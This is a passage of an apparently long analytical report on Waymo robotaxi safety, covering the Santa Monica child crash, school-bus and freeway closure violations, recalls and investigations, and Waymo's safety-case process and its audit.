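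The model has two parts. The first predicts when a person starts to respond, and Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo based it on real drivers' responses in crashes and near-crashes. It treats a response as the result of surprise, meaning that a driver expects other people to behave in a certain way and acts once the scene has departed clearly enough from that expectation. The second part, which John Scanlon and colleagues developed, predicts the evasive maneuver. Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the one with the best outcome. This makes the model harder to beat, because a real driver has to pick a maneuver without knowing how it will end.

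Kusano and colleagues support using NIEON as a benchmark by citing a test on reconstructions of fatal crashes. When the model replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's surprising move, it prevented 84 percent of the serious-injury risk. This is good evidence that the standard is demanding, but much weaker evidence that the model can predict, to within a mile or two per hour, how fast a person would have hit this particular child.

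Waymo relies less heavily on the model in its own testing, where it compares its software with NIEON over groups of similar scenarios because beating NIEON in every variation isn't feasible. Kusano and colleagues note that applying the model sometimes takes expert judgment, and peer review of the model doesn't cover the judgments Waymo made in this case. The blog post also omits information an outsider would need to repeat the calculation, including how far away the car was when the girl appeared and what reaction time Waymo assumed for the human.

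Much of this research comes from Waymo, and the 14 mph figure is the company's estimate about its own crash. Four of the seven contributors to *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which presents a newer model of how people avoid crashes, worked for Waymo. The company also funded part of the research at Delft University of Technology. Its involvement doesn't make the models wrong, and it has published more about them than it had to.

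### Three-tenths of a second

A simplified example shows where a gap between 14 and 6 mph could come from. Stopping takes two stages. The car first keeps going at its original speed while the driver reacts, and then it brakes. If it starts at speed v₀ and slows at a constant rate a over a distance d, its speed v at the end is given by

v² = v₀² − 2ad

Suppose the girl comes into view when the car is 24 feet from the point of impact, and the car brakes hard on dry pavement, slowing by 25 feet per second every second. Neither number comes from Waymo. At 17 mph, the car travels about 25 feet per second.

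A driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds travels 20 feet before the car starts to slow, which leaves 4 feet for braking. The formula gives 25² − (2 × 25 × 4) = 425, and the square root is the impact speed, about 20.6 feet per second, or 14 mph. A driver who reacts in 0.5 seconds has 11.5 feet left for braking and hits the girl at about 5 mph. The assumed numbers come close to both of Waymo's results, with the 0.3-second difference in reaction time accounting for the entire difference in impact speed.

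The human estimate is also sensitive to the assumed reaction time. If the driver reacts a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed falls from 14 mph to about 12 mph, and if the driver reacts a tenth of a second later, it rises to about 16 mph. Models of human reactions are not precise enough to justify a single figure without a range.

The next table uses the same distance and braking but varies the starting speed. The last column is for a driver who is slow to notice, perhaps because of a phone.

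| Starting speed | Impact speed, 0.5-second reaction | Impact speed, 0.8-second reaction | Impact speed, 1.5-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 5 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph | 15 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time | 12 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time | 7 mph |

At any given starting speed, a faster reaction is as good or better. But a driver with the slower, 0.8-second reaction avoids hitting the girl when passing the school at 12 mph, while the driver with the faster reaction hits her at 17 mph. The table probably understates the value of going slowly, because it is calculated as if the girl were standing still. She was nearly clear of the car when it hit her, and a slower car would have given her a little longer to get across.

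For the Waymo itself, the result doesn't depend on the assumed distance or braking. Over a given distance, the same braking always reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced it by 17² − 6² = 253, and a car starting at 15 mph stops after a reduction of only 15² = 225. The speed limit 40 feet back was 15 mph. If the Waymo had been going that speed when the girl came into view at the same spot, and had reacted and braked in the same way, it would have stopped before reaching her.

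### Would a careful driver have been going slower?

Waymo's comparison starts when the child appears. It estimates what a person would have done "in this same situation", which seems to mean that the person is also going 17 mph. The comparison leaves out the speed a driver would have chosen in the seconds before the child appeared, because Kusano and colleagues built their tests to measure how well the car responds to conflicts that somebody else starts.

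If the comparison starts a few seconds earlier, as the car turns out of Pearl Street, it also covers the choice of speed. The car's sensors could not yet detect the girl, but the school, the time of day and the line of tall vehicles could be known, and the car had just let out a passenger at the school. A driver who notices those things might slow down and watch the gaps between the vehicles. If Engström and colleagues are right that reactions depend on surprise, such a driver might also react sooner, because a child running out at drop-off time would be less surprising.

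The same crash can therefore support opposite verdicts. The car may have reacted better than any attentive human and still have hit a child whom a cautious human would have avoided. Kusano and colleagues describe reasonable driving as being attentive and unimpaired. But the draft international standard they quote, ISO 34502, offers "a competent and careful human driver" as one possible benchmark, and being careful takes more than being attentive. California's basic speed law also requires more than attention, since it forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions, whatever the posted limit.

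Waymo can fairly reply that its car was going 8 mph below the limit, and that in the example above, an attentive person driving at the limit would have hit the girl at the full 25 mph. If a robotaxi had to be able to stop for anyone who might step out from behind a parked vehicle, it would have to drive very slowly on many Los Angeles streets, and people would go back to cars with worse drivers.

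That reply is stronger for ordinary streets than for this one. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph adds five seconds to a 300-foot stretch of road, and a robotaxi company can program that for school mornings without slowing the rest of its service. But we don't know how fast people drive there. If careful parents also pass that queue at 17 mph, then critics are holding Waymo to a higher standard than those parents, which may be right but is a different argument. Someone could find out by measuring speeds with a radar gun for a week of school mornings. The fleet's low rate of pedestrian injuries doesn't settle whether 17 mph was too fast there, because a fleet can do well on average and still drive too fast past schools.

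### The hearing and the investigations

Peña's written testimony doesn't mention the crash. His reply to Cruz drew on Waymo's own analysis. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, that analysis found that the car did less harm than a human driver would have. That may well be true, but it addresses only the question about reactions.

Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the crash. The following Wednesday, January 28, it filed the required crash report and published a blog post about the collision. The wider public first learned of the collision from that post, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, the same day. The evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system.

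NHTSA wrote that it would investigate whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around. It also expected to examine what Waymo did after the impact and how the company intends its cars to behave in and near school zones, including whether they keep to posted speed limits. The speed limit question matters here because the preliminary NTSB report doesn't give the car's speed in the 15-mph zone it had just left.

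The agency then sent Waymo a long list of questions. It asked how often each car had driven through a school zone or stopped in one for a passenger, how Waymo maps the zones and determines their speed limits, and how the cars recognize children and groups of children. It also requested video starting 30 seconds before contact, an explanation of the system's decisions, any simulations, and any relevant software changes made or planned. These records could show whether the car was treating the street as one that called for extra care or only as one with a 25-mph limit. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers are blank.

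As of early December 2026, NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed the evaluation or upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the next stage. The school-bus inquiry described in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) is separate. The NTSB hasn't announced a probable cause. Its investigations often take one to two years, and it has said it intends to recommend ways to prevent similar crashes.

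## Breaking a traffic rule without causing a crash: school buses and closed freeway lanes

Waymos in Austin and Atlanta broke the rule against passing stopped school buses about 30 times in a few months, without hitting anyone. Investigators haven't said that the Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica broke any traffic rule.

Drivers must stop for a school bus while children are getting on or off, and stay stopped until they have finished. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on a hinge. Children who live across the street often walk around the front of the bus, which can hide them from passing drivers. Drivers therefore have to stop even when they see no children, because they could hit a child they can't see. A driver who passes the stopped bus without hurting anyone was relying on luck.

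These violations can't appear in a crash rate. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, so an illegal pass of a school bus without contact isn't counted, but the distance driven is, which lowers the crash rate very slightly.

A better measure of rule-following is the share of encounters in which the car breaks the rule. It is related to injuries in a simple way:

expected injuries = encounters × share with a violation × chance that a violation injures someone

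Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses in a school year and illegally passes 1 percent of them, and that one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child. The fleet would commit 100 violations a year and injure a child about once every ten years. If a software change made violations ten times as common, there would be 1,000 the next year, an obvious increase. But the expected number of injuries that year would rise only to one, with a 37 percent chance of none. Counting violations would therefore reveal the problem long before counting injuries would.

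### How the school-bus violations began

Waymo explained the original fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on December 10, 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On August 20, Waymo released software that changed how the system predicted what other road users would do, and the new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

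The first case Waymo knows of happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children getting off. These may be the same event, although Waymo describes a car that slowed rather than stopped. The Atlanta case reached the news, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17. The agency had only one incident on record, but its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) described earlier incidents as likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

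Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while studying a rise in such events. On October 30 an internal safety committee decided to release a fix before the next regular software release, and Waymo installed it on every affected car between November 5 and November 17. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14.

The Austin school district, using cameras mounted on its buses, had documented more violations, 19 by November 24, when the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo. At least five came after Waymo said it had issued an update, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Government Technology quotes the district's description of the worst case, in which a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, "while the student was still in the road".

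### The request to stop at school hours

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students were commonly traveling to and from school. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools made a similar request. In the November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had complied with the district's request or planned to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix. The district told Reuters that Waymo had refused to stop operating at those times, and that on December 1 another Waymo car had passed a bus loading students.

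Waymo had a reasonable case for refusing. School buses run all over a city, so the request amounted to closing the Austin service for part of every school day. Many of its passengers would have ridden with human drivers instead, who also pass school buses illegally. But the pause would have been temporary, and it would have removed a risk Waymo already knew about. Waymo later accepted a similar restriction on freeways, where it stopped driverless rides until it could correct a fault.

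Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, eight days after the email. The company called it voluntary, which is correct in that NHTSA had not ordered it. All 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove. Its main value was to put the fault and the remedy on the public record and let NHTSA ask later whether the remedy had worked.

### Violations after the fix

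By December 12, Austin officials had pointed to at least three violations since Waymo finished the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). The district's total had reached 23 by late January, and Atlanta's public schools had recorded six. The NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026, the day of the Santa Monica crash. Peña responded that none of the incidents had involved a collision. He was confident that Waymo was safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

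An empty Waymo met a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12. According to the NTSB's first findings, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, but it drove on with the stop arms still out after a remote assistance agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. Waymo's November fix addressed a different cause, so it could not have prevented this violation. Two days after the incident, the district reported another violation involving a bus on a special-needs route.

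At the hearing three weeks later, Peña said that Waymo was evaluating every event and had already changed its software. The recall filing confirms the software change and gives the dates. Waymo had given a similar assurance late in 2025, when its director of product management, Vishay Nihalani, said that the company had "analyzed the situation and implemented fixes", according to Good Morning America. By the time Peña testified, the district had recorded several violations since the update. On March 25 a Waymo passed another Austin bus while children were boarding, and the NTSB added that case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

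NHTSA's latest step is more damaging to Peña's answer. On November 6, 2026, the agency closed its evaluation and opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency kept the total confidential. Most of the violations on Austin's January list came before that date in November or within a week after it, so NHTSA probably knows of many later violations that are not on the list.

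The fix could have helped even if most incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while roughly 35 school weeks passed between the end of the update and the new query. If NHTSA counted incidents over the whole period, more than half would have come after the fix even if the weekly number had fallen by two-thirds. The fleet also grew, so incidents per school bus encounter could have fallen further than incidents per week.

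Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That period includes about five months of school, excluding summer vacation. Waymo had linked 12 citations in seven weeks to the original fault, so if the statement is right, something has probably improved. But violations can occur without a citation. Waymo found its first known case through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a ticket for it.

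Waymo changed its software before the hearing, but this did not end the violations. Only Waymo and NHTSA have the numbers that would show how much it reduced them. The recall query was still open in early December 2026, and NHTSA could press for a new or wider recall if it finds the remedy inadequate. The NTSB's investigation is also open. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

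### Are human drivers any better?

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. Austin's school district had recorded thousands of violations in the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the bus that the Waymo passed, four of them while the Waymo was still waiting.

These totals can't show whether Waymos or human drivers behave better, because there are far more human drivers. Comparing them requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for its count, broken down by car, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Without that count, only a very rough estimate is possible.

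If "thousands" means 5,000, the two dozen or so violations by Waymos would be about 0.5 percent of the total, and Peña's claim would hold only if Waymos made up more than 0.5 percent of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Americans drive about 9,500 miles per person per year, so people in a city of a million, roughly the size of Austin, drive about 180 million miles a week. If a quarter of Waymo's two million weekly miles were in Austin, its share of the city's driving would be a little under 0.3 percent. Its share of the traffic near school buses could be higher, because people do much of their driving on freeways, where school buses don't pick up children.

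The estimate is too rough to show whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than human drivers that fall. They may have been somewhat worse, about the same, or, if the district's total was much larger than 5,000, somewhat better. But there is no evidence here of an advantage like the one Waymo has in pedestrian injuries. Its cars never get impatient or look at a phone, so they ought to have been much better than human drivers at obeying a stop arm.

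### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on November 12, 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Freeways have construction zones, where people work on foot with little more than a row of cones between them and the traffic. A car traveling at 60 mph covers 88 feet every second and will probably kill a worker it hits.

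In Phoenix, one Waymo on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars received information about closures. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as it neared the merge, according to The Washington Times (2026). The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again and paused freeway rides nationwide.

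Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles on June 17 with only a brief outline of the remedy, and added the details on July 2. In the later version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes. The system either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause closely resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases the software wrongly put a sensible goal (keeping out of a bus's way, avoiding a hazard) ahead of a traffic rule.

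The remedy was supposed to make the cars better at recognizing construction zones, give those zones higher priority and slow the cars down inside them. It also allowed remote agents to help more if a car entered one. Waymo wrote that it began to resume freeway operations on June 25, and all of its driverless cars had the new software by June 29. Nusca says passenger rides on freeways gradually returned from late July. Both dates could be right if Waymo first sent the cars out empty or with its own staff.

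Rivers reports from the recall documents that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. That is 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. Waymo may have driven more on freeways in the fall, so the rate per mile could have fallen, but this is a poor result for a remedy meant to keep the cars out of such lanes. None of the fall incidents involved a collision or an injury.

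### The California order

California's DMV did not wait for an injury before restricting Waymo. Its November 11 order applies to the company's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In a statement to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), department spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the DMV had found "an imminent hazard to public safety" in the cars' "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, where workers and equipment were present. He said that a Waymo's apparent attempt to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break had contributed to the decision. The restrictions and corrections that followed May 18 had not prevented the new incidents.

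Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, but it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Its latest recall for closed lanes has no lasting fix yet, so the interim remedy is to keep driverless cars off freeways. In the recall for police hand signals, Waymo had corrected the software before it filed.

Police in California can also now record violations that involve no crash. The California State Assembly notes in a background paper on the DMV's new regulations that officers can issue notices of noncompliance when an automated vehicle breaks the law. If the state published these notices along with the miles driven, outsiders could track compliance with traffic rules over time, much as they now track crash rates.

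### Do violations foretell serious harm?

NHTSA's investigators wrote to Waymo that cars breaking school-bus laws "may increase the risk of crash, injury, and property damage". Waymo conceded in its recall filing that passing a stopped bus may carry more risk of a collision than waiting. The disagreement is about how much these violations should matter when the fleet injures so few people.

The first reason to take these violations seriously is that they recur. Insurers charge drivers more after a speeding ticket because the habits that lead to tickets also cause crashes. A robotaxi's violation reveals less about the rest of its driving, since it can come from a single fault, such as the miscalculation about blocking buses. But every car with that software has the same fault and will repeat the violation under the same conditions, and with enough repetitions a child or a worker will eventually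 be in the way.

The absence of injuries so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If 30 illegal passes injured nobody, the true chance of an injury per pass could still be as high as about 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For the 24 freeway entries, the limit is about 12 percent, and even that is too low because several cars entered the same closure on the same night and so were not independent tests. The true chances are probably far smaller, but a few dozen events are too few to show that, and in at least one case a student was in the road.

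Waymo's best answer is that a Waymo passing a school bus is less dangerous than a person doing the same thing. Its recall filing says the sensors that detect pedestrians "remained fully functional" during the violations. This matters because a human driver who passes a school bus may not have noticed it. But the sensors were also working in Santa Monica, where the car could not stop in time for a girl who came out from behind an SUV. A school bus hides even more of the road than an SUV does, so the danger depends heavily on how fast the cars were going when they passed. The recall filing gives a speed for only one of them, which slowed to 5 mph before driving on. If it kept to that speed, it could have stopped almost at once.

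One objection to this whole argument is that injuries are what matter, and Waymo's injury record already reflects every risk its cars take, legal or not. Peña cited the pedestrian part of that record when he announced the school-bus recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and added that high standards also meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The objection is right about total risk, because if illegal passes had often injured children, Waymo's figures would include those injuries. A parent deciding whether the streets are safer with Waymos on them should give those figures more weight than a list of violations.

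Crash data is much less useful for detecting a new fault. The school-bus software was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles. Over that distance, Waymo's usual rate would lead to about 0.5 pedestrian injury crashes, compared with about six for average human drivers. If the fault had doubled Waymo's rate, the expected number would have risen only to one. That change would have been too small to detect in the crash data, but footage from the bus cameras revealed the fault within weeks.

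Waymo can't yet compare its freeway crash rate with that of human drivers, because its human benchmark covers only surface streets. Such a comparison would help, but it would require a lot of driving because serious freeway crashes are rare. In the meantime, evidence about how the cars behave around closures is more useful. California wants that evidence before it lifts the ban, so Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

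## The safety case: how Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo has to judge whether its cars are ready every time it changes its software or opens in a new city. Crash records aren't enough to decide this, because they cover only past driving. Waymo therefore uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Peña asked Congress to require one from every manufacturer of automated driving systems.

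The idea of a safety case comes from industries such as nuclear power, rail and oil, where it is too dangerous to wait for accidents and learn from them. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's main public account of its method, notes that companies often did this kind of analysis only after a disaster. It cites the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people.

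### A safety case for one claim

A safety case has four parts. The claim is what the company wants to show. The evidence is the test results and records that support the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. The setting is the vehicle, software, places and conditions that the claim covers. Waymo takes its definition from UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles that lists the topics a case must cover without prescribing how to argue them.

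Waymo has published its method but not the safety case itself, so this example is invented. It concerns a driverless car running one software release on Austin's surface streets. The claim is that the car stops for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stays stopped until the lights are off and the arm is folded.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car recognizes a school bus and its signals | Tests on images of buses from many angles, by day and night |
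| When it recognizes them, it stops in time | Braking trials on a closed course |
| It stays stopped until the signals are off | Simulations, and drives with a specialist behind the wheel |
| If it can't read the signals, it stops and asks a remote agent | Logs of past requests |

The last row of the table only requires the car to send a question to the agent. The main claim depends on the agent answering correctly, and nothing in the table supports that. In the January 12 violation in Austin, the car did what the table requires. According to the NTSB, it stopped and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and it broke the law only after the agent replied "No".

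ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard usually called ISO 15026-2, defines an argument as valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument in the table is invalid because it lacks a premise. Adding the premise "agents always answer correctly" would make it valid but unsound, because agents sometimes answer incorrectly.

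A small gap can matter a lot. Suppose the car can read the signals in 980 of every 1,000 encounters and makes a mistake in one of those 1,000 times. In the other 20 it asks an agent, and agents are wrong one time in 20. The expected number of violations is

(980 × 0.001) + (20 × 0.05) = 0.98 + 1 ≈ 2

A company that assumed the agents' answers were always right would expect only one violation. Half the violations would come from 2 percent of the encounters, and testing the car alone would never reveal that half.

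The row about staying stopped has a different weakness, because its evidence applies to only one software release. Waymo introduced the original school-bus fault in a new release in August 2025, and even perfectly accurate tests of the previous release could not have detected it. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car passes fewer than one bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation, and it would have to start again after any release that changed the relevant behavior. Simulation can supply that many encounters if the simulated buses and traffic are realistic enough.

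Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticized safety cases because people tend to fill them with favorable evidence, often after they have made up their minds. Waymo responded by adding two columns to its tables, one for the limits of each argument and one for rejected alternatives. A good entry under limits in the example would be "assumes the agent is right", but the column helps only if somebody thinks of that assumption.

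In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars added to the gridlock while they waited for overwhelmed remote agents. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, his written replies to senators after the hearing, Smith (2026) wrote that Waymo had planned for signals failing individually but not for a somewhat wider failure. A federal advisory committee that he helped lead had warned about dead traffic signals and slow communications a year earlier. Smith credited Waymo with explaining publicly what went wrong. He noted that the outage had affected only part of one city, and argued that a credible safety case must plan for regional blackouts, earthquakes and mass evacuations.

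### The twelve methods

Waymo clears a car for the road through a readiness review that uses twelve methods. The safety case is its argument that this review is good enough. Crash data then show whether the review's predictions were right. Waymo's goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a standard that also appears in federal vehicle safety law. The standard allows some risk, and how much is unreasonable depends on what society will accept.

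Each method has its own acceptance criterion. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe all twelve.

| Method | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | What could fail, how likely that is, and the worst plausible harm |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and what it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each written requirement |
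| Collision avoidance testing | How the car responds to conflicts that others start, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
| Rules of the road | Test scores, and rates of violations per mile or of success per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
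| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause grave injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve serious open risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff spot new dangers on the road and act on them |

The method for traffic rules measures the success rate per encounter, which is the best measure for school buses, but only for behaviors that Waymo has prioritized. Either Waymo had not prioritized stopping for school buses, which is one of the clearest traffic rules, or its predicted success rate for the August 2025 release was probably too optimistic.

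Collision avoidance testing, which uses the attentive-driver model NIEON, doesn't cover the choice of speed before a child appears, so another method has to cover it. Waymo had considered that choice, since the 2023 paper gives "a driving policy to constrain speed in the presence of occlusions" as an example of a safeguard. A cautious driver would have done nearly the same beside the line of tall vehicles on 24th Street.

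Favarò and colleagues published none of the targets in 2025, so outsiders can learn what Waymo measures but not how good the results have to be. They wrote that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measures to use. No method outranks the others, and a release that misses one target doesn't automatically fail, although single events have blocked deployments. This flexibility is reasonable because no single number captures everything that could go wrong.

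### Who approves a release

Three groups take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders combines the reports into a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and makes the final decision on the release. Peña told the senators that the board consists of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of Waymo's two chief executives.

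Peña wrote that Waymo does not update its software, add mileage or vehicles, or change its service areas without this review. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) mentions only "safety-relevant" software updates, so someone has to decide which updates qualify. The August 2025 release changed how the cars drove, so it should have needed approval under either description. If Waymo followed its procedure, the board approved the software the cars were running when they drove past school buses.

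The board can also attach restrictions, such as capping the fleet's mileage, dividing the miles among cities, excluding conditions such as dense fog, or releasing the software in stages. A staged release is a sensible precaution, but it is poor at revealing problems in rare situations, such as encounters with school buses, because a small number of cars runs into few of them. The August release had reached most of the fleet before the first violation that Waymo knows of.

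This arrangement makes senior executives answerable for each release. But all three work for a company that earns money by expanding, and one of them runs its product. Peña's written testimony doesn't mention a veto for the safety officer. As a board member, Peña was also defending decisions he had helped make.

Waymo does separate some of the roles. The experts who write the safety case are not the people who run the twelve methods, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias.

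### What the auditors checked

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited the safety-case program, and Waymo (2025) announced the result that November. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the case, and interviewed employees to check whether they applied those policies consistently. They found that the program conformed to ISO 15026-2 and to a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

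ISO 15026-2 sets out the structure and vocabulary of these arguments but, according to its introduction, "does not place requirements on the quality of the contents". The best practice from AVSC (2025) does guide assessors in judging whether arguments are credible and where they have gaps. But AutoVision News (2023) listed Waymo among the consortium's core members, and SAE Update (2024) reported that members must agree unanimously before the group publishes a best practice. If Waymo was still a member in 2025, it could have blocked the document that its auditors used. Industries often write their own standards, and this one may be good, but it isn't an outside test of Waymo's safety case.

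An audit can confirm that a company follows its safety process without establishing that its vehicles are safe. A health inspector may confirm that a restaurant has a rule about checking the refrigerator's temperature and that the cooks follow it. That is useful to know, but the inspector still hasn't measured the temperature. In the school-bus example, auditors could have found every claim, piece of evidence and counter-argument properly filed while the cars were passing buses. Waymo was installing its first school-bus fix the same month it announced the audit.

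The audit makes it more likely that people at Waymo use the safety case. Peña described the audit accurately to the senators, telling them that the program adhered to the two standards. Waymo's announcement, which also covered an audit of remote assistance, claimed that the work "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", but reviewing policies, interviewing staff and visiting a site can't verify that much.

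### Should the law require one?

The best argument for requiring safety cases is that nobody has a good test to use instead. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that federal vehicle standards must "be stated in objective terms", so a safety-case requirement would be a standard "like no other". Objective tests work well for brakes, but no fixed test course could include everything a robotaxi meets in a day, and a company could tune its software to pass the course. A safety case lets each company argue that its car is safe based on the car's own design. It also records the reasoning, so that after a failure an investigator can ask which claim was wrong and who accepted it.

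Waymo has supported the idea since 2021, when it proposed that manufacturers should begin by certifying their own safety cases. This resembles existing practice, since American carmakers already certify their own vehicles. But NHTSA can buy a car and measure how quickly it stops, while a safety case is an argument that someone has to read and judge. That judgment isn't independent if everyone who reads the case works for the company.

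Critics with little else in common have objected to this. *Driverless Cars* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, criticizes a House bill for relying on words such as "sufficient" and "appropriately" and for letting manufacturers "grade their own homework". Todd Spencer, who heads an association of independent truck drivers, wrote to the House committee in March 2026 that companies might never have to show the government their safety cases, according to *The Trucker*. Truck drivers have an interest in slowing automation, but *Reason*, which doesn't share that interest, also found no requirement for outside review.

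Smith's testimony for the hearing, *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), called for the safety case to be a "living document" that people question rigorously and update routinely. He later warned that the House bill might require a safety case only when a vehicle is first sold. A case written for a Waymo sold in early 2025 would not have covered the August 2025 software. Smith would also judge the company itself, including whether it explains its failures and what it has learned from them. Judging the company is a useful addition, but its trustworthiness is at least as subjective as a safety case.

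Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor, told a House subcommittee that he is the main author of UL 4600 (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023), which makes his criticism harder for Waymo to dismiss. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, written in January 2026, he called the school-bus failures "a collapse of Waymo's safety argument". Waymo's cars had kept passing stopped school buses after the company said it had fixed the problem, so he saw no reason to trust its testing. He also doubted that miles driven on older software could show that the current version was safe. He argued that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain, and avoided them, until it could prove that its cars handled them properly.

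Koopman's word "collapse" is too strong for Waymo's argument about injuries, because the reduction in injury crashes held steady in the months after he wrote. His criticism is much more convincing against Waymo's claim that it catches faults before release and can tell when it has fixed them. The freeway recall of June 2026 did not keep the cars out of closed lanes, which further weakened that claim.

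Koopman also quotes Waymo's reply to an Austin television station that asked about the latest school-bus violation. Waymo began by citing its 12-fold reduction in pedestrian injury crashes. Waymo's own method calls for evidence about both overall rates and the car's behavior in particular situations, because, as Favarò and colleagues warned in 2023, the overall rates can hide that behavior.

A stronger law would require an outside assessor to read the safety case and its evidence, and would let the assessor reject the case. It would also require the company to update the case after major software changes and serious failures. Regulators would set some of the thresholds, an idea Waymo's researchers have accepted in principle. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2026) even give guidance for rating claims and evidence, though they call it "not conclusive on its own".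 The assessor would need many engineers, but Cantwell and Smith both describe NHTSA's automation office as small.

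## Remote assistance and remote driving

When a Waymo can't interpret the road ahead, it can request help from a person in an office. Waymo calls this remote assistance and says it has never used remote driving. If that is right, the people in the office only advise the car, which still drives itself. Someone using a joystick and a live video feed is clearly driving, and someone telling the car that a road is closed is clearly not, but much of the work that robotaxi companies describe falls between the two.

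### The two definitions

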